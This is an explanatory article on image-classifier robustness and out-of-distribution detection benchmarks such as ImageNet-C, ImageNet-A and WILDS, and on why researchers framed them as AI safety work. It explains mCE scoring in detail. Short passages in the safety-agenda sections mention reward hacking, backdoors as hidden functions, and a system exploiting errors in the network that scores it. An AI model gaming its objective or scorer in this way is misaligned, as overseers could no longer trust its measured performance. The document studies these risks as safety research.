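# Robustness and out-of-distribution detection benchmarks as machine learning safety research

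## What do distribution shift, robustness and out-of-distribution detection mean?

Robustness and out-of-distribution detection benchmarks are test sets for machine learning models whose inputs differ from the models' training data. Most of the well-known ones test image classifiers, and researchers released them between 2019 and 2021. Some of those researchers presented the work as a contribution to AI safety, reasoning that a system that fails on unfamiliar inputs without warning can cause accidents. Researchers have since disagreed about whether higher scores mean safer systems or only better classifiers.

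### Training and testing an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, which nobody sets by hand. Engineers collect pictures with known labels and measure how far the program's answers fall from the right ones; this measure is the loss. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, so that the average loss over the training pictures goes down. The technical name for this ordinary kind of training is empirical risk minimization. Given *n* training pictures *x* with labels *y*, it looks for the classifier *f* that makes

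$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

as small as possible, where ℓ is the loss on a single picture. Nothing in the formula refers to pictures from anywhere other than the training set.

Most of the benchmarks discussed here use ImageNet as the training set. The full collection has more than 14 million photographs, sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English, but "ImageNet" usually means ImageNet-1K, the smaller version used in an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng et al., 2014) describes how it was built. The organizers searched Flickr and image search engines for each of 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the right object. The 2012 edition, which became the standard, has 1,281,167 training images. The organizers collected more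 pictures the same way and split them at random into a validation set of 50,000 and a test set of 100,000. They kept the test labels secret. Most papers use the validation set as their test set and report accuracy on it. A model's accuracy on these unshifted pictures is called its clean accuracy.

A held-out set of this kind is used to estimate a model's error rate over everything the data source could produce, which nobody can measure directly. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses *D* for the distribution the pictures come from and *S* for the finite test set. The error rate on *S* is a sound estimate of the error rate on *D* as long as *S* is a random sample from *D* and nobody has tuned the model to *S*. With 10,000 test pictures, chance alone then moves the measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point either way, at 95%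 confidence. A high score is therefore good evidence about performance on further pictures from *D*, which are called in-distribution, but weak evidence about pictures from any other source, which are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

The reason is that training rewards any pattern that lowers the average loss, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of tortoises and sea turtles. A person can tell them apart by the shell and the feet. But people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background also predicts the label, and a classifier may come to depend on it. A test set from the same source has the same regularity, so a classifier that relies on the water scores about as well as one that relies on the shell. The difference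 shows up only when they are tested on images that break the pattern, such as a sea turtle on a beach.

A model's accuracy can drop even on new data collected to match the original test set. Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure, including the instructions for the workers, and the model that had scored highest on the old set, at 82.9%, got 72.2% on the new one. They attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures in the new set rather than to years of tuning on the old one. The size of the real drop is uncertain. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) reports a later re-analysis that found a statistical bias in how the new set was built and estimated that correcting for it leaves a drop of 3.6%.

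### Two kinds of shift, two tasks

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It is normal in deployed systems. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) mentions tumor classifiers trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used at others, and wildlife classifiers trained on one set of camera traps and then used on new ones.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, *P(x)*, while the relation between input and label, *P(y|x)*, stays the same. For example, fog lowers the contrast in a photo of a dog and half hides its outline, but "dog" is still the correct label and is still on the classifier's list. Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that were absent from training. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex* as an example, because ImageNet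 contains triceratops but not *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Even if such a picture is sharp and well lit, every label available to the classifier is wrong.

These definitions have been fairly stable. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) organized its survey of the field around them, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses them. The two kinds of shift can occur together, as in a picture of a *T. rex* in fog, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. Nobody can check the assumption of covariate shift in the strict sense without correct labels for the new inputs. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, regard this as a particular problem for safety, since a system that relies on the assumption can fail silently when it is false.

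The two cases call for different responses, so there are two tasks. The classifier should still label the foggy dog "dog". OOD generalization means giving the right answer on shifted inputs whose label is on the list. The classifier should decline to label the *T. rex*, or pass the picture to a person. OOD detection means flagging inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Amodei and colleagues made two similar demands in 2016, that a model should often perform well on the new distribution and that it should detect when it is performing badly. The second demand is broader than OOD detection because it also covers a foggy dog that the classifier mistakes for a wolf.

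The two tasks can conflict. A detector that flagged every foggy picture would be correct in that fog was missing from the training data, but it would make the classifier useless in fog. For this reason, most work on OOD detection looks only for semantic shift, and Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial. They allow exceptions, such as a medical image classifier whose makers may want it to refuse any scan that deviates from the training data, even one that shows a familiar disease. Which shifts a system should handle and which it should flag therefore depends partly on what its designers want, and a benchmark has to define in advance which pictures count as OOD.

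### Confidence and pretraining

OOD detection needs some signal that an input is unfamiliar, and the cheapest one is already inside the classifier. Its last layer produces one raw number *z* for each class. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest *p*, and the literature calls that largest *p* the classifier's confidence. There are two reasons for caution in treating confidence as the probability that the prediction is right. First, the exponential turns modest leads in the raw numbers into near-certainties. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Second, the values must sum to 1 over the listed classes, which leaves no probability for the input belonging to none of them.

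Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that a network's confidence can be misleading. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and then gave it random noise. Its confidence averaged 91% on the noise and 86% on the test digits it got wrong. A single confidence value is a poor guide, but comparing values across inputs is more useful, because confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar and misclassified inputs than on inputs the network gets right. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore proposed ranking inputs by their highest softmax probability. The negative of this probability serves as an anomaly score, which is higher for inputs that look less familiar. Researchers grade anomaly scores by how well they separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty,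 Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", though statisticians and computer vision researchers had already worked on similar problems under other names, such as anomaly detection and open-set recognition.

What counts as unfamiliar to a model also depends on how much it has already seen. In pretraining, engineers train a model on a large, general dataset. They then fine-tune it, which means training it for a shorter time on the task they care about. The models that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested in 2020 include one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million labeled images in some 21,000 classes. Another was pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures, with the users' hashtags as labels, and then fine-tuned on the 1,000-class ImageNet set.

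This complicates the definitions above. ImageNet's builders told their workers to leave out paintings and drawings, so a cartoon of a lighthouse is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on ImageNet. Instagram has many such pictures, so the same cartoon may not be new to the Instagram model. The *T. rex* pictures have a similar problem. They come from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection from the same project, and Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues warn that their dataset becomes trivial for a model trained on that collection. A model can therefore score well under "shift" because it handles unfamiliar images well or because few of the images were unfamiliar to it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

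### Average case and worst case

A classifier is robust to a distribution shift to the extent that it stays accurate under that shift. The word "robustness" needs a qualifier, because in much of the literature of the 2010s it meant resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. Attackers usually start from a clean image and search for a tiny change to its pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that changes the model's answer.

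Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, set the two notions side by side. Let *C* be a collection of corruptions such as fog, snow and motion blur, weighted by how often they occur in the world, and let *c(x)* be the picture *x* after corruption *c*. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

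In words: apply one corruption to pictures from the ordinary source, find the share that the classifier still gets right, and average that share over all the corruptions. If accuracy were 60% in fog, 50% in snow and 70% under blur, and the three were equally common, the result would be 60%. Adversarial robustness, in a frequent formulation, is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

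Here δ is a change to the pixel values, and the condition under the minimum keeps its size below a small budget *b*. The formula takes the accuracy that remains after the most damaging change within the budget. (Read literally, it uses a single δ for every picture. Attackers in practice craft a new one for each picture, which is harder on the classifier.)

Average accuracy is measured on corruptions such as snow, which don't depend on the classifier, whereas minimum accuracy depends on a search for the δ that most harms a particular classifier. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that most adversarial examples of this type transfer only to models of the same family. The minimum also excludes thick fog, which changes a picture far more than any small budget allows. A model could therefore do well on either measure and badly on the other. The minimum can never exceed clean accuracy,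 because δ = 0 is always allowed, while the average could in principle, although corruption nearly always lowers accuracy in practice.

The minimum is more relevant to someone worried about attackers, and the average is more relevant to a car in bad weather. But the average depends on the weights in *C*, and no one knows how often fog and blur occur across all the uses of a classifier, so any benchmark of this type substitutes a list of corruptions that its makers chose.

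Some datasets fall between the two notions. To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues searched large collections of ordinary, unaltered photographs and kept those that a particular classifier got wrong, a procedure known as adversarial filtration. The pictures are natural, as in the average case, but they were selected adversarially.

### The main datasets, by date

- 2016: Hendrycks and Gimpel set standard tasks for OOD detection, which pair existing image, text and speech datasets with unfamiliar data.
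- 2019: ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 types of simulated noise, blur, weather and digital damage, at five strengths each, to ImageNet's validation pictures.
- 2019: ImageNet-P, from the same paper, turns validation pictures into short sequences of slightly changed frames and tests whether the prediction stays the same.
- 2019: ImageNetV2, from Recht and colleagues, has 10,000 new photographs, collected by the original ImageNet procedure.
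- 2019: ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang and colleagues, matches the validation set in classes and size but consists of sketch-like images.
- 2019: ImageNet-A, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 7,500 natural photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, selected by adversarial filtration.
- 2019: ImageNet-O, from the same paper, has 2,000 pictures of things outside the 1,000 classes, selected because a classifier confidently gave them one of its own labels.
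- 2020: ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- 2020: StreetView StoreFronts, from the same paper, has shopfront photographs in which the country, the year or the camera changes.
- 2020: DeepFashion Remixed, also from that paper, has clothing photographs that vary in object size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom.
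- 2020: Real Blurry Images, the paper's fourth dataset, has 1,000 naturally blurred photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.
- 2020: WILDS, from Koh and colleagues, gathers ten datasets with shifts from real uses, among them medical slides, satellite images, online comments and computer code.

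## Why did researchers present these benchmarks as safety work?

An image classifier that mistakes a dog in fog for a wolf harms nobody. Calling this a safety problem requires arguing that the same weakness would be dangerous in a system that people depend on or one that acts on its own. Amodei and colleagues made that argument in 2016, three years before ImageNet-C appeared.

### Accidents and distributional change

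Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote for other machine learning researchers. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. The group thought researchers could discuss accidents usefully without such scenarios, and that raising them led to vague speculation, so they looked for problems that could be studied on existing systems. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems.

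"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed five problems and grouped them by where the design goes wrong. With negative side effects and reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective. With scalable oversight, the designer can judge behavior correctly, but this takes too many resources to do often. With unsafe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, but the system behaves badly because it has formed wrong beliefs from too little data or badly chosen data.

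"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional cleaning robot as its running example. A robot trained on factory floors might use harsh cleaning materials that could do a lot of harm in an office. It might also try to wash office pets with soap, having never encountered a pet before.

Amodei and colleagues worried about machine learning systems that are confident when they are wrong. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings transcribes noisy ones very poorly, yet it is often highly confident in the wrong transcription, and some of the group had seen this in systems they trained themselves. If a classifier gives a wrong medical diagnosis with enough confidence, nobody flags the case for a human to inspect. An autonomous agent might overload a power grid because it is wrongly sure that a region is short of electricity. A safety check that relies on a trained model, such as a vision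 system that judges whether a route is clear, can fail without warning for the same reason. The group granted that systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech recognizers, have limited potential for harm, and they were more concerned about systems with more autonomy.

They then reviewed possible remedies. One is to reweight the training data. Let *p₀* be the distribution of the training data and *p\** the distribution in use. Under covariate shift, where *P(y|x)* is the same in both, the expected loss in use is

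$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

For example, suppose that 1% of the original pictures show fog, but half of the pictures in use do. Each foggy picture then gets a weight of 50 and each clear one a weight of about 0.5. A classifier that misclassifies 40% of foggy pictures and 10% of clear ones has an error rate of about 10% before weighting and 25% after, and 25% is its correct error rate in use. But the estimate depends heavily on a few foggy pictures, and its variance becomes very large or even infinite as the two distributions differ more. Reweighting can't account for fog if none of the original pictures show it.

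Another remedy is to estimate a model's error rate on new data without any labels. Some methods do this by assuming that several predictors make their mistakes independently. If two yes-or-no classifiers each err at a rate *e* and do so independently, they disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the inputs, so a disagreement rate of 18% implies that each is wrong 10% of the time (assuming that both are right more often than not). But the mistakes may not be independent. When Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A, they found that pictures chosen to fool one network also fooled networks of other designs. Classifiers with the same weaknesses can agree on a wrong answer, and the method would then underestimate their error rate.

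Amodei and colleagues also considered training on many distributions at once, which one of them had found to help in speech recognition. They asked what a system should do once it detects a situation it isn't equipped to handle. It could ask a person, though it may not know what to ask or have time to wait for the answer. It could also switch to a cautious policy or gather more information, as when a robot moves closer to a speaker it can't hear well.

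"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment that resembles the later benchmarks, in which researchers would train a state-of-the-art speech system on a standard dataset and test it on others, such as noisy and accented speech. The system's answers on the new data didn't have to be good, but its confidence had to be calibrated, so that answers given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. ImageNet-C also trains on clean data and tests on noisy data, but its score counts only errors. A classifier that is wrong about a foggy picture with 99% confidence scores the same as one that is wrong with 20% confidence. ImageNet-C thus tests whether a model performs well on new data, but not the paper's other demand, that the model know when it is performing badly.

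### What the benchmark papers claim

Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves used the phrase "safety-critical" in the abstract, introduction and conclusion of the ImageNet-C paper. It is an ordinary engineering term for things like brakes and flight controls, and none of the three passages mentions advanced AI. They made their strongest claim in the abstract, where they wrote that ImageNet-C shows "which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications". Their evidence is a ranking of classifiers by their errors on corrupted ImageNet pictures. The ranking would help someone choose a classifier for a hospital or a car only if the classifiers ranked in the same order on that application's pictures and on the errors that matter there. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not test either condition.

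They also suggested that corruption robustness might be a better measure than clean accuracy of future progress in representation learning, which is the work of getting networks to extract useful features from data. So from the start they offered the score both as a safety measure and as a measure of how good vision systems were becoming.

The ImageNet-A paper refers to safety less directly. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues justify their two datasets by pointing to weaknesses that models share and misleading background cues that models pick up. The word "safety" doesn't occur in the abstract, introduction or conclusion. The researchers come closest to mentioning it in the last sentence, where they call performance under distribution shift an important research aim because people are deploying models in "increasingly precarious real-world environments".

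Koh and colleagues created WILDS because they wanted methods that hold up under real distribution shifts, so that people can deploy models reliably. They chose its datasets with experts in fields such as medicine and wildlife monitoring, and some of the applications, especially tumor detection, have obvious stakes for people. They didn't present WILDS as AI safety research in their abstract or introduction, but Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues placed it in a safety agenda in 2021, when they listed it beside ImageNet-C as an existing robustness benchmark.

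The link to the 2016 agenda is also looser than the shared vocabulary suggests. Neither the ImageNet-C paper nor the ImageNet-A paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The clearer links are shared researchers and funding. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the 2016 paper while at Stanford and later worked on ImageNet-A. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded Paul Christiano's part of the 2016 work and gave the grant that Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge for ImageNet-C.

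WILDS had funding from the U.S. National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes include risks from advanced AI. The acknowledgments in its sequel, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), list both again and add DARPA, the research agency of the U.S. Department of Defense. Individual contributors to the sequel also had support from Apple, Microsoft Research and Google. The preprint of the ImageNet-A paper has no acknowledgments, so its funding is unclear. These grants show that organizations worried about AI risk thought the work, or the people doing it, worth funding. They are weak evidence of the researchers' own intentions and don't indicate whether the benchmarks reduce risk.

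### The fullest statement, in 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made the case explicitly. Dan Hendrycks had led the work on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, and two of his three co-authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had helped write the 2016 agenda. Hendrycks held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. By this time he and his collaborators were using the safety label freely. *Unsolved Problems* cites their paper on PixMix, a data augmentation method, which has the subtitle "Dreamlike Pictures Comprehensively Improve Safety Measures".

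"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines ML Safety research as machine learning research aimed at making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks. A long-tail risk is one of many events that are each rare. The paper focuses on cases where greater capabilities can be expected to decrease safety, or where safety problems are otherwise likely to get harder within the decade. It divides the field into four areas.

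| Area | Aim | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand hazards | Rare extreme events; adversaries |
| Monitoring | Identify hazards | Anomaly detection; calibrated and honest outputs; hidden functions such as backdoors |
| Alignment | Steer machine learning systems | Learning human values; acting on them; gaming of imperfect objectives; revising objectives; unintended consequences |
| Systemic safety | Reduce hazards in the surroundings of deployed systems | Machine learning for cybersecurity; better-informed decisions by institutions |

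The image benchmarks fall under robustness, and OOD detection falls under monitoring. ImageNet-C fits the definition of ML Safety research awkwardly. Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported that gains in accuracy explained most of the gains in corruption robustness, so models were scoring better as they became more capable. The benchmark therefore has to qualify under the definition's other clause, as a test for a problem that will get harder for other reasons.

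Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues argue that future systems will operate in environments that are larger, more connected and have more feedback loops, and that such environments produce more extreme events. Their main example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Stop signs are a more everyday example. A self-driving car should obey a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and ignore one that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each of these cases is rare, but there are many of them, and developers had not solved the problem even with petabytes of driving data.

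Rare errors can cause more total damage than common ones. If an ordinary error costs one dollar and happens once in 100 inputs, while a rare error costs a million dollars and happens once in a million, then ordinary errors cost an average of one cent per input and rare ones cost a dollar. A random sample of 50,000 inputs, the size of ImageNet's validation set, has only about a 5% chance of containing even one of the rare errors, so ordinary testing would usually miss most of the expected damage. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues don't expect the market to solve this problem, because they think companies have a reason to make their products partly robust but little reason to prepare for events outside all previous experience.

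This is a good argument for testing on unusual inputs, but a weaker one for the benchmarks that existed. ImageNet-C measures average performance on corruptions that its makers chose for being common. A fixed set of pictures also lacks the kind of feedback loop that made the Flash Crash so severe. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues seem to have seen this gap, since they ask for further benchmarks with extreme shifts that are hard even for people and with environments that change in response to a system's outputs. ImageNet-A fits the argument a little better, because its makers attribute many of the errors models make on it to unusual arrangements of objects in a scene.

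The case for anomaly detection draws on high-reliability organizations, such as those that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work is dangerous and complicated, yet they have been relatively successful at avoiding catastrophes. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues cite an article on this record by Thomas Dietterich, who co-created ImageNet-C. High-reliability organizations are preoccupied with failure and look for early signs of it. If similar organizations come to run powerful AI systems, they will need detectors that warn them when something unfamiliar is happening. A detector could also trigger a fail-safe, or catch people who misuse a system in ways that nobody has seen before.

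Operators who get too many false alarms from an anomaly detector stop responding, and false alarms are hard to avoid when anomalies are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies while raising a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs. In a million inputs, it flags 950 real anomalies and 49,950 normal inputs, so about one alarm in 54 is real. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for high recall and few false alarms, and say operators also need to know where an anomaly came from and whether it is dangerous. They concede that detectors for large images still couldn't reliably recognize random noise as anomalous.

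The researchers who compare anomaly detectors to pressure gauges in power plants don't discuss one difference. A gauge is separate from the reactor and doesn't share its faults, but a classifier's confidence, used as an anomaly score, comes from the same network that makes the mistakes. The network can therefore be wrong with high confidence and raise no alarm, which is the silent failure Amodei and colleagues warned about in 2016.

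### From a corrupted picture to a safer advanced system

Together, these works suggest an argument connecting better scores on ImageNet-C to safer advanced AI systems, though none of the researchers sets it out in full. The argument needs at least five steps, and some are better supported than others.

1. A classifier with a better ImageNet-C score copes better with shifted pictures in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich argue for this, though briefly: the corruptions are "diverse and numerous", so progress on them should indicate general gains. They also asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions and supplied four others for tuning. Koh and colleagues cite evidence against the step. Some models were robust to corruptions but not to shifts between datasets, and one method that helped on a standard vision dataset consistently did harm on satellite images.

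2. Coping with common corruptions prepares a system for rare and extreme events. This is an assumption. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues argue that rare events matter, which is a different claim, and their request for new benchmarks suggests that they didn't think the old ones sufficient.

3. A system that makes fewer mistakes under shift, or that flags them, causes fewer accidents. Amodei and colleagues argue for this through examples such as the misdiagnosis and the power grid. The examples are plausible, but they are hypothetical, and they turn on misplaced confidence, which the ImageNet-C score leaves out.

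4. What makes image classifiers robust will also make advanced systems robust. Both the 2016 and the 2021 groups argue that the *problem* will persist as systems become more autonomous and their environments more complex. That the *solutions* will carry over is an assumption. The most concrete mechanism in the 2021 paper concerns a system trained to maximize a score that comes from another neural network. Such a system has an incentive to find inputs that the scoring network wrongly rates highly, so the scoring network must withstand a deliberate search for its errors. That calls for adversarial robustness, which ImageNet-C was designed not to measure. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues do suggest that training against the worst case may also help with natural extremes, but ImageNet-C would need the reverse to be true.

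5. A more robust and better monitored system is safer overall, even if its designers haven't solved alignment. Here Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues offer a real argument, the "Swiss cheese" model from accident prevention: every layer of protection has holes, and several layers together stop more hazards than one. They call their version highly simplified and insist that safety needs all four areas. The model assumes that each layer only ever blocks hazards. Robustness may not behave like that, since a system with the wrong goal would also pursue it more reliably in unfamiliar conditions. They touch on a related danger when they mention "competent errors", in which an agent skillfully carries out the wrong task, such as booking a flight to the wrong city.

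## How does ImageNet-C score a classifier, and what did it first show?

Whether a better ImageNet-C score indicates that a classifier handles shifted images better in general depends on which images the test contains and how the score combines errors.

### Building the images

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that apply the 15 types of damage to ImageNet's validation pictures at five severities each. This gives 75 damaged versions of every picture, or 3.75 million images in total (*Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, 2019). Each damaged picture keeps the label of the original.

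The table lists the 15 corruption types. Its last column gives the error rate of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, averaged over the five severities. AlexNet's error rate on the undamaged pictures is 43.5%.

| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Grain in low light | 88.6% |
| | Shot noise | Random variation in the light that reaches the sensor | 89.4% |
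| | Impulse noise | Stray wrong pixels from bit errors | 92.3% |
| Blur | Defocus | A lens out of focus | 82.0% |
| | Frosted glass | A view through a frosted window | 82.6% |
| | Motion | A camera that moves quickly | 78.6% |
| | Zoom | A camera that rushes toward the object | 79.8% |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7% |
| | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7% |
| | Fog | Fog | 81.9% |
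| | Brightness | Changes in daylight | 56.5% |
| Digital | Contrast | Changes in lighting and in the object's color | 85.3% |
| | Elastic | Small regions that stretch or shrink | 64.6% |
| | Pixelate | An enlarged low-resolution picture | 71.8% |
| | JPEG | Artifacts of file compression | 60.7% |

Real fog varies even when its density doesn't, so Hendrycks and Dietterich randomized the corruptions where they could, and each foggy image has its own fog pattern. They describe the severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". At the highest severity, it may be impossible to recover the label from the image. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, reuses the corruptions but leaves out severity 5 because it often obscures the object. ImageNet-C counts severity 5 like the rest, so some of the errors in every score may be unavoidable.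 We can't tell how many, because Hendrycks and Dietterich didn't test people on the images.

The mix of corruptions also shapes the score. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*) object that three of the 15 types are noises and four are blurs, while none is an occlusion, a translation or a rotation. To show that the noises overlap, they trained copies of one network on five animal classes from ImageNet and added a single kind of noise to each copy's training pictures. The copy trained on speckle noise kept 96% of its clean accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise, against 79% for a copy with ordinary training. Blurs overlapped too, as training on defocus blur raised the share of clean accuracy kept under glass blur from 74% to 98%. If this holds for ImageNet-C, seven of its 15 types, nearly half the average, test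 little more than two abilities. It may hold less well there, since telling birds from fish is much easier than sorting pictures into 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning on one type of blur was not enough for a network to handle others.

The file format also affects the scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared the released files with pictures corrupted in memory just before the test. A network trained on noisy images classified 67.5% of the pictures with Gaussian noise correctly in memory, but only 40.3% on the released files. An ordinary copy of the network dropped only from 40.3% to 36.6%, so the benefit of training on noise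 shrank from 27 points in memory to about 4 on the files. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The instructions on the project's code page, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using the released files so that everyone tests on identical images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the two versions of a corruption as separate tests.

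The project also offers datasets with smaller images, such as CIFAR-10-C, which are quicker to run but a poor substitute for ImageNet-C. In an earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that results on 32×32-pixel images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

### What a classifier may train on

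ImageNet-C is meant to measure how a classifier handles corruptions it has not been trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people handle new corruptions easily, for example when someone invents a new Instagram filter. A network trained on the 15 corruptions would get a score that overstated its robustness to other corruptions. The 2018 version of their paper ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions, but the 2019 version only discourages it and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did.

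Researchers may otherwise train on ImageNet's training set and any other dataset. They may also use ordinary augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures, such as crops and mirror images. They may add distortions that are not in the test, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give uniform noise as an example. Like the Gaussian noise in the test, uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, so some allowed training closely resembles the discouraged kind.

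Choosing a new method's settings by its ImageNet-C score would fit the method to the test, so the benchmark provides four extra corruptions for tuning, one per group: speckle noise (which is stronger on brighter pixels), Gaussian blur, spatter (which imitates rain or mud on the lens), and saturate (which makes colors more or less intense). They are not fully independent of the test. If noises overlap as much as Laugros and colleagues found, tuning a method on speckle noise also tunes it for three of the 15 test corruptions.

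### Corruption error and mCE

Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the share of pictures that classifier *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error adds up the classifier's errors over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The mCE can exceed 100 because each corruption error is a ratio to AlexNet's error. A classifier that got every picture wrong would score about 129, based on the AlexNet error rates that *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists.

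The classifier's error is divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet errs on 92.3% of pictures with impulse noise but on 56.5% of those with altered brightness, so a raw error of 50% would be excellent for impulse noise but mediocre for brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE becomes a plain average of error rates.

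However, the baseline affects how much each corruption type counts toward the mCE. One extra percentage point of error on brightness raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one extra point on impulse noise, because AlexNet's error on brightness is lower. A different baseline could therefore reverse the ranking of two classifiers with different strengths. Scores computed with different baselines are also not comparable. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, keeps the formula but uses a different reference model and averages over 49 corruption types.

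### Relative mCE

A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being good at classifying pictures in general. To separate this from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a second measure, which counts only the rise in error from clean to corrupted pictures:

$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

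The relative mCE is the average of this over the 15 types. (Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula without the inner brackets, which makes it ambiguous. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) includes them, and only this reading reproduces the published scores.)

Suppose the baseline errs on 40% of clean pictures and 80% of corrupted ones, and a new model errs on 20% and 60%. For simplicity, let the corrupted figure be the same for every type and severity. Then

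$$\text{CE}=\frac{60}{80}=75\%\qquad\qquad\text{Relative CE}=\frac{60-20}{80-40}=100\%$$

The new model makes a quarter fewer errors than the baseline on corrupted pictures, so its mCE is better. But corruption raises both models' error rates by the same 40 percentage points, so the new model's lead is no larger than it was on clean pictures, and by the relative measure it is no more robust.

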